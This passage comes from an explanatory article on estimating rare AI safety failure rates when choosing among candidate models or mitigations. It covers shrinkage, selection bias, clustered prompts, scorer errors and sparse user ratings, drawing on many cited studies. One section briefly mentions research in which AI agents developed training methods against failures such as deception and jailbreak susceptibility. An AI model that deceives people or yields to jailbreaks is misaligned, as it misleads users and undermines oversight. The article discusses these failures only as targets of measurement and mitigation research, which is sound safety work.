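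However, that reference value describes SIREN's own rule for deploying prompts, which only slightly favors better prompts. A prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets just 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, which the best prompt should exceed. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data accuracy of its own deployment rule, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the 1.0-to-3.1-point gap was thus a real difference between deployment rules, and the winner's curse was small in this experiment.

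### Better estimates without better decisions

Hu and Tang's model also gives a rule for accepting rewrites, which is to select the one with the highest posterior mean and accept it only if that mean is positive. When all rewrites are tested on the same number of items, shrinkage does not change their ranking, so the rule differs from greedy acceptance only in when it keeps the current instruction.

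The Bayes rule, with a prior from pilot runs, helped on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the greedy rule accepted a rewrite in 44% of decisions and lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayes rule did 0.77 points better than the greedy rule, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in only 8% of decisions. However, about 59% of the rewrites it accepted were harmful.

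The advantage disappeared over whole runs with reused items. Runs with the Bayes rule ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below greedy runs, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1. This interval is compatible with no difference, but with at most a very small benefit. The rule did worst on GSM8K, where it lost 5.7 points and the prior came from a single pilot run. Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half did not help either, ending 1.6 ± 1.2 points below greedy acceptance.

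The prior may be part of the difficulty. In the single decisions, a prior from a different model on the same task still did better than greedy acceptance. A prior from a different task also avoided the losses from greedy acceptance, but was no better than an ordinary significance test. This supports using records from earlier models when the tests and kinds of candidate are similar, but distrusting them otherwise.

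Hu and Tang also tried estimating the prior during the run from the candidates' own scores, which is the empirical Bayes approach. In one setting with 64 items, this ended 6.2 points below greedy acceptance. An early version failed more severely because its estimate of how much true gains vary fell to zero. It then gave every rewrite the same positive expected gain, left over from earlier rounds, and accepted rewrites that had scored worse than the current instruction. The run's true gain fell from a peak of 18.4 points to 5.8 at the end. The same boundary estimate of zero leads to complete pooling, but in an automatic loop it can cause a series of bad choices as well as a poor estimate.

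A stricter rule performed much better in a smaller study by an independent researcher. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had small Qwen models change their prompts, reused 40 items to decide which changes to keep, and used a separate pool of 120 items to measure how often the accepted changes had failed to help. When one large improvement was available among many useless changes, 30% to 42% of the changes that greedy acceptance kept were false improvements. On the same maths task with no large improvement available, the share was 72% to 100%, and runs accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes.

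The PACE rule compares a new prompt with the old one through a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and ignores items that both prompts get right or both get wrong. Each remaining item multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the new prompt was right and by 0.5 if the old one was. The rule accepts the new prompt when the wealth reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the wealth cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds for one candidate on fresh items, not for a whole run or for the best of several candidates.

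In the main experiment, PACE accepted only the one planted improvement, which was easy to recognise because it was worth 57 to 74 points. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average. The improvements in Hu and Tang's runs were smaller, and using McNemar's test, a conventional strict test, led to scores 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC than greedy acceptance. Whether a strict test does better than greedy acceptance depends on how common and how large the real improvements are.

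A rule like this would hardly ever accept anything when failures are rare. With these bets, reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least eight more wins than losses. In the running example, A had no failures and H had seven, so A wins on all seven prompts where they differ. The wealth reaches only 17.1, so the developer would have to keep H.

### Rare successes and a small refusal test

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied correct answers that were nearly as rare as safety failures. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers and tested whether it could then solve problems it had never solved before. As a control, they ran the same tests repeatedly on a copy without this training.

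An unchanged copy of the model attempted each of 60 competition maths problems 128 times and never solved 25 of them. In a second evaluation, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. A measure in current use would have counted those 7, or 28%, as new abilities. Across 110 pairs of evaluations of the unchanged model, the share counted this way averaged 17.6%.

A problem with no correct answers in 128 attempts resembles a candidate with no failures in 500 trials, and the repeated tests show how much such zeros can depend on luck. But Xu and colleagues measured rates for problems, not competing checkpoints, and did not shrink them. Instead, they pooled eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem and left only 10 problems without a correct answer.

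Requiring two correct answers instead of one still left an average false-gain rate of 5.8% over all 110 pairs of evaluations, although the original pair had no false gains. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%. A developer can run a similar check by testing one checkpoint several times and comparing the spread of its counts with what the Poisson distribution predicts. Drawing new prompts each time includes the variation from prompt selection, whereas repeating the same prompts measures only the randomness in the model's answers.

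*Phantom Gains* also contains the only safety measure in the four studies. A test with 10 prompts suggested that self-training had made the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats of the test then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The middle result was statistically significant on its own, so anyone who had run only that test would have reported a loss of safety. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. These results show that small safety tests can mislead, but they provide little evidence about shrinkage because the study did not involve choosing among candidates and refusals are not rare events.

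### From accuracy to rare failures

Selection overstates the chosen option's performance, large errors remain in single cases after shrinkage, and reused items introduce shared error. None of these effects depends on anything particular to accuracy, so they should carry over to failure counts, though their sizes may not. Rewriting an instruction can change accuracy by many points, while neighbouring checkpoints may differ far less, which would call for heavier shrinkage.

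The recommended audit size does not apply to rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.6%, 64 fresh trials would show no failures 68% of the time. If the prior in the running example is right, a fresh audit of the selected candidate needs 1,200 trials (the prior strength of 700 plus the candidate's own 500 trials) to be as accurate on average as the candidate's posterior mean. Shrinkage therefore compares much better with a small audit when failures are rare than it did in Hu and Tang's runs.

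A developer can use both. If the original prompts had no part in training or earlier selection, the developer can add the fresh trials to the old ones. If A failed 3 times in another 500 trials, its posterior mean would become (4.2 + 3)/(700 + 1,000), or 0.42%.

If the developer has used the prompts for many rounds, the old counts and the prior fitted to them may both be too low. The developer can first measure this shared error with fresh trials spread over all eight candidates. 1,200 such trials should produce about 7 failures if the old suite was representative, and about 14 if every true rate is twice the old estimate. The developer can then use the fresh results to set the group's rate before shrinking A's estimate toward it.

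## What records of AI testing show about failure counts

The pooled models assume that trials are independent, that scores are correct, and that any extra variation in the counts comes from real differences between candidates. Published records of AI tests provide a check on these assumptions. Most of the records concern accuracy or fairly common failures, but they still show where the models are likely to go wrong when failures are rare.

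### Checkpoints that look best on a small test

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and at first choosing checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The winning checkpoint, at step 750, got 66.7% right on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, two sets of factual questions. On 500 questions from each set, it got 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking.

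Luck alone could produce a drop of this size. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 55.6% gets 20 of 36 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and this checkpoint got 24. If seven equally good checkpoints each answered a separate set of 36 questions, the best score would average about 24. But the 36 questions may have been easier than the other 500, and the two scores are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributed.

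Verma reports two sets of results from the larger test, which used 500 questions per dataset. The same version of the model averaged 30.8% accuracy in one set and 23.1% in the other, a gap too wide to be explained by sampling error alone. Verma lists possible causes, including differences in the question files, the method of extracting answers and the state of the search index, but does not resolve the conflict. This version ranked first among the related versions in both sets.

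Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint and warns against ever using 36. For rare failures, however, 500 trials measure the rate less precisely, relative to its size, than Verma's 36 questions do. With an error rate of 44%, the standard deviation of the measured rate on 36 questions is 19% of that rate. With a failure rate of 0.6%, the standard deviation on 500 trials is 58% of the rate, and bringing it down to 19% would take about 4,800 trials.

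In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the final 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the best and worst of these checkpoints were only 1.7 percentage points apart. If 30 equally good models each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions and got half of them right, chance would typically spread their scores over more than 6 points. The checkpoints' scores were closer together because they all answered the same questions and probably got mostly the same ones right.

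A range of 1.7 points among 30 checkpoints corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. For a model that gets half the questions wrong, that is less than 1% of the error rate. If rare failure rates varied as little between checkpoints in relative terms, the prior strength at a mean of 0.6% would be well over a million trials, and the right estimate for every checkpoint would be the group's rate. Rare failures may vary more than this, since a small change to a model could switch a few prompts from safe to unsafe. But the result suggests that late checkpoints from one run need much heavier shrinkage than a set of different mitigations.

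Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting values or in the order of their training data. Benchmark scores that varied a lot across the last few checkpoints also varied a lot across repeated training runs. A developer can therefore use the late checkpoints of an old run to roughly estimate how much luck in training affects a measure, without training more models. They also found that averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints gave better predictions of how larger models would compare. Adding up the failure counts from five neighbouring checkpoints with 500 trials each would give 2,500 trials for comparing one training run with another. The total describes the run as a whole, so the developer still has to assume that the checkpoint they deploy is typical of it.

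### Failures that come from the same few prompts

Developers often run each prompt several times because a model's answers vary. The repeats are not independent trials if some prompts cause far more failures than others. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts, running each prompt three times per model at temperature zero, the setting that adds the least randomness. The average failure rate was 14.4%, with three models failing roughly 7% to 11% of the time and the fourth 31.9%. In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers failed. If each model's failures had been spread over the prompts at random, only about 65% of the pairs would have had no failures.

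The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this clustering. At ρ = 0, repeating a prompt is as informative as trying a new one, and at ρ = 1 every repeat gives the same result as the first. A beta-binomial model with the same ρ for all four models reproduces the 81.7% when ρ is about 0.8. Answers vary more at higher temperatures, which should lower ρ, so the examples below assume ρ = 0.5.

If a test repeats each prompt m times, each trial is correlated with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the failure count by

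1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 50 prompts with 10 repeats each, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. Dividing the 500 trials by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of about 91, so the test measures the failure rate as precisely as 91 independent trials would.

| Design of a test with 500 trials | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, once each | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 prompts, 5 times each | 357 | 167 | 119 |
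| 50 prompts, 10 times each | 263 | 91 | 61 |
| 10 prompts, 50 times each | 85 | 20 | 12 |

Repeating the same prompts more times soon adds little information. With ρ = 0.5, a test with 50 prompts can never provide more information than 100 independent trials. In a companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater collected 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts. At this correlation, they would provide as much information as about 178 independent trials. To compare temperatures, Broadwater computed intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses to account for clustering.

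Broadwater argues that a test with only a few samples per prompt systematically underestimates risk. This is true of the share of prompts that ever fail, which rises as the developer repeats them, but the average failure rate has the same expected value whether each prompt runs once or 100 times. With a fixed number of trials, new prompts give a better estimate of that rate than repeats do. Repeats help the developer find prompts that fail only occasionally and fix those failures.

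Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence. With 50 prompts, 10 repeats and beta-distributed failure rates across prompts, a candidate with a failure rate of 0.6% has no failures 41% of the time, compared with 5% for 500 independent trials. The 95% upper limit for A's rate would then be about 2.0% instead of 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the effective sample size of 91 would give 3.3%, which is too high because the effective sample size describes the variance of the count and not the chance of a zero.)

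Giving each candidate its own set of prompts damages the pooled models most. Suppose all eight candidates have a failure rate of 0.6%, and each answers a different set of 50 prompts 10 times. The counts still average 3, but their variance is about 16.5 instead of 3, because some candidates happen to get more of the difficult prompts. A moment fit that assumes a variance of 3 would attribute the excess to true differences between candidates, giving a = 0.67, a prior strength of 111, and a weight of 0.82 on each candidate's own data. A candidate with no failures would get an estimate of 0.11%, although its true rate is 0.6%.

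In the running example, the variance of the failure counts was 5.14. If the 500 trials were 50 prompts run 10 times each, a within-prompt correlation of only 0.08 would account for all of the extra variance, and A's estimate should be 0.6%. A developer can check for such correlation by counting how many different prompts produced the failures. If H's seven failures all came from one prompt, they are weak evidence of H's overall rate.

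Once a developer has estimated the clustering factor, the simplest correction is to divide both the failures and the trials by it before using the posterior mean formula. If the prior strength really is 700 and the factor is 5.5, A has no failures in 91 effective trials, and its estimate rises from 0.35% to 0.53%. Giving every candidate the same prompts also helps, but the correction is still needed because each candidate may be prone to fail on different prompts.

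### The cost of measuring rates below 0.1%

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, measured failure rates well below those in the running example. They turned school maths problems into nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. For each version, they scored a model's majority answer from several attempts, which removes many random slips.

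On one template, with 16 attempts per answer, the failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The estimates came from up to a million evaluations. To reduce the number of answers they had to generate, the researchers stored 16 to 40 answers to each version and drew the votes from those. Storing 16 answers to each of 100,000 versions still requires 1.6 million answers. When a model had no failures in a million evaluations of a template, the upper end of the 99% interval was 0.00053%.

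In a test with 500 independent trials, there is a 55% chance that none of these three models would fail, leaving no failures from which to fit a prior. Estimating the lowest of the three rates to within about 10% would require around 100 failures, which would take about 390,000 trials.

The rates have a standard deviation of about half their mean, close to the ratio in the running example's prior. But with a mean of 0.04% instead of 0.6%, the same relative spread corresponds to a prior strength of about 11,000 trials, and the failure rate observed in 500 trials would get a weight of only 0.04. Three models from different companies on one maths template are a poor basis for a prior, but the calculation shows that estimates from the same number of trials need much heavier shrinkage when failures are rarer, even if candidates differ just as much in relative terms.

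Clustering was extreme in these data as well. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used this to save effort. Their program starts with random versions, notes which values appear in the failures, and then tests those values more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, it weights each failure by

(chance of drawing that version at random) / (chance of drawing it under the new scheme)

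This reduced the number of evaluations needed for a given precision by a factor of 156 in the best case, and by a factor of more than 2 in most cases. It saved almost no evaluations where failures were more common and less concentrated.

These weighted failures no longer follow a Poisson distribution, so a developer can't enter them directly into the Poisson-gamma model. One workaround is to convert the estimated rate into an equivalent count. A rate with a standard error of 10% of its value is about as precise as one based on 100 failures, so the developer can enter it as 100 failures in whatever number of trials gives the same rate.

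### When the scorer makes mistakes

The maths problems have known answers, so scoring them is easy. Safety tests often rely on a person or another language model to judge whether a response was harmful. Let s be the share of real failures that the scorer catches and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that the true failure rate p is 0.05%, the scorer catches 90% of real failures (s), and it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses (f). In 100,000 trials there are 50 real failures, of which the scorer catches 45. It also flags about 500 harmless responses, so 92% of the recorded failures are false alarms. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which imply a violation rate of 0.0559% on internal safety tests. If a scorer wrongly flagged one harmless response in 2,000,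 false alarms alone could produce about nine-tenths of a rate that size.

Solving the equation for p gives a corrected rate of (measured rate − f)/(s − f). For the running example's measured rate of 0.6%, with s at 90%, the corrected rate is 0.33% if f is 0.3%, 0.11% if f is 0.5% and zero if f is 0.6%. The developer would have to know f very precisely. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.05 points takes about 20,000 responses known to be harmless. Having people reread the 24 flagged responses takes much less work and removes most false alarms, but finding missed failures would require checking some of the other 3,976 responses.

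Shrinkage can't correct either kind of error. If the scorer flags the same share of harmless responses from every candidate, all the recorded rates rise by about the same amount, and real differences between candidates become harder to see. With f at 0.5% and a perfect catch rate, true rates of 0.05% and 0.10% become 0.55% and 0.60%. If false alarms are more common for some candidates, perhaps because of their writing style, the model's estimates will include that difference, and the developer may choose the candidate whose style triggers fewer false alarms. A mitigation that makes harmful answers less obvious could also lower the recorded count without lowering the failure rate.

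In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) recommends checking judges against carefully reviewed cases. Agreement between two judges isn't enough, because they may share a bias. For example, language models used as judges can favour longer answers or answers like their own.

Even with perfect scoring, the definition of failure can greatly change a comparison. In Broadwater's companion paper, Gemma 3N failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful responses counted as failures. Adding cases where the model should have refused raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent text as well lowered it to 2.5. The spread of true failure rates also depends on the definition, so a developer who borrows a prior from earlier tests should check that they used the same one.

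### Estimates from sparse user ratings

After release, a developer can try to check a candidate's failure rate against users' ratings, but few users leave ratings, and unhappy users are more likely to. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, applied a hierarchical beta-binomial model to this problem, pooling data across topics of conversation instead of candidates.

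They started from a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every response. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, and 62.5% of responses met this standard. They then simulated user ratings in 18 topics. Satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of responses, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating. The table shows each method's results from the ratings alone.

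| Method | Estimated share satisfactory | 95% interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26.2% | not given | 36 points |
| Beta-binomial, partial pooling across topics | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% | 26 points |
| Separate response rates for happy and unhappy users, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% | 32 points |
| The same model with informative priors on response rates | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% | 8 points |

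In 50 repeated simulations, the ordinary beta-binomial model, which uses partial pooling, gave narrow 95% intervals that never contained the true value. The ratings don't contain enough information to determine how many users were satisfied. For example, a topic with 1,000 conversations would get 40 positive and 60 negative ratings if 40% of users were satisfied and 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users responded. It would get the same counts if 80% were satisfied, with 5% of satisfied and 30% of dissatisfied users responding.

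The successful model assumed in advance that satisfied users rate about 7% of conversations and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. It made no strong assumption about quality. Its assumptions were close to the simulation's settings, where satisfied users' response rates averaged 7% and the typical ratio was about 3. The model's intervals contained the true value in all 50 simulations, but they were typically about 40 points wide. When Morandi and Viswanathan made both groups equally likely to respond, these informative priors led to an error of 12.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for the ordinary beta-binomial model and 2.5 for the plain average.

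A developer who uses complaints to check A's failure rate faces the same difficulty with far fewer real failures. If the developer receives three times as many complaints as A's posterior mean implies, the estimate may have been too low, or users who saw a failure may have been especially likely to report it. Reading a random sample of conversations avoids this problem, but at a failure rate of 0.35% the developer would have to read about 290 conversations to find one failure.

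### Retests and changed inputs

Choosing among many mitigations is becoming easier to automate. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's other abilities. An agent that tests many methods and keeps those with the best scores is exposed to the optimizer's curse.

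According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, the strongest methods also reduced failures on benchmarks withheld from the agents, in simulated conversations with several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So the improvements on the original benchmarks were not just luck. But these retests used different questions or a different model, so a change in the size of the improvement could come from selection, the new conditions or both. A developer would measure post-selection surprise by comparing the winning score with the same method's score on new items from the original benchmarks.

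*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a retitled version of the paper, adds a comparison with 28 experienced researchers. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, without the repeated attempts that the agents had. Their methods did worse than the agents' best. Results from new tests are the fairer basis for this comparison, because the agents had more chances to benefit from luck.

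For a deployed candidate, the two sources of error simply add up:

rate in use − reported rate = (true rate on test inputs − reported rate) + (rate in use − true rate on test inputs)

The first bracketed term is post-selection surprise, which shrinkage reduces. The second depends on how users' inputs differ from the test inputs, and shrinkage can't correct it.

Zhao uses a term from software engineering, the operational profile, for the mix of tasks and conditions that users bring. The failure rate in use is the average of the failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by how often that kind occurs. Suppose a candidate fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5% of manipulative ones. If 10% of the test prompts are manipulative, its true rate on the test is 0.59%. In use, the rate would be 0.20% if 2% of prompts were manipulative and 1.08% if 20% were. Safety suites often contain many difficult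 prompts because they are meant to find failures, so the rate in use may well be lower than the rate on the test.

The mix of ordinary and manipulative prompts can also change which candidate is best. Suppose one mitigation fails on 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 3% of manipulative ones, while another fails on 0.05% and 5%. If 10% of prompts are manipulative, the first has the lower failure rate, at 0.48% against 0.55%. If only 2% are, the second does, at 0.15% against 0.26%. A developer who tested with the first mix but deployed with the second would choose the worse mitigation, even if they had measured both test rates perfectly.

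If the developer knows roughly how often each kind of prompt occurs in use, they can estimate a failure rate for each kind and weight the rates by those frequencies. This leaves fewer failures in each category, so shrinkage becomes more important, and the categories have to capture the differences that affect failure rates. In the maths template where 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7, doubling how often users enter that fraction would raise the failure rate by about 80%. A developer who sorted the prompts by length or topic would not have predicted this increase.

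Seemingly trivial changes to prompt formatting or model settings can also affect results. Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting the same prompts changed an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In Broadwater's companion paper, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. Held-out trials in the original format and at the original temperature would confirm the original rate without revealing such a change. To measure it, the developer needs trials with the prompts and settings that users will have. Attackers will also keep changing their prompts as they learn what works, so the developer has to repeat those trials after release.
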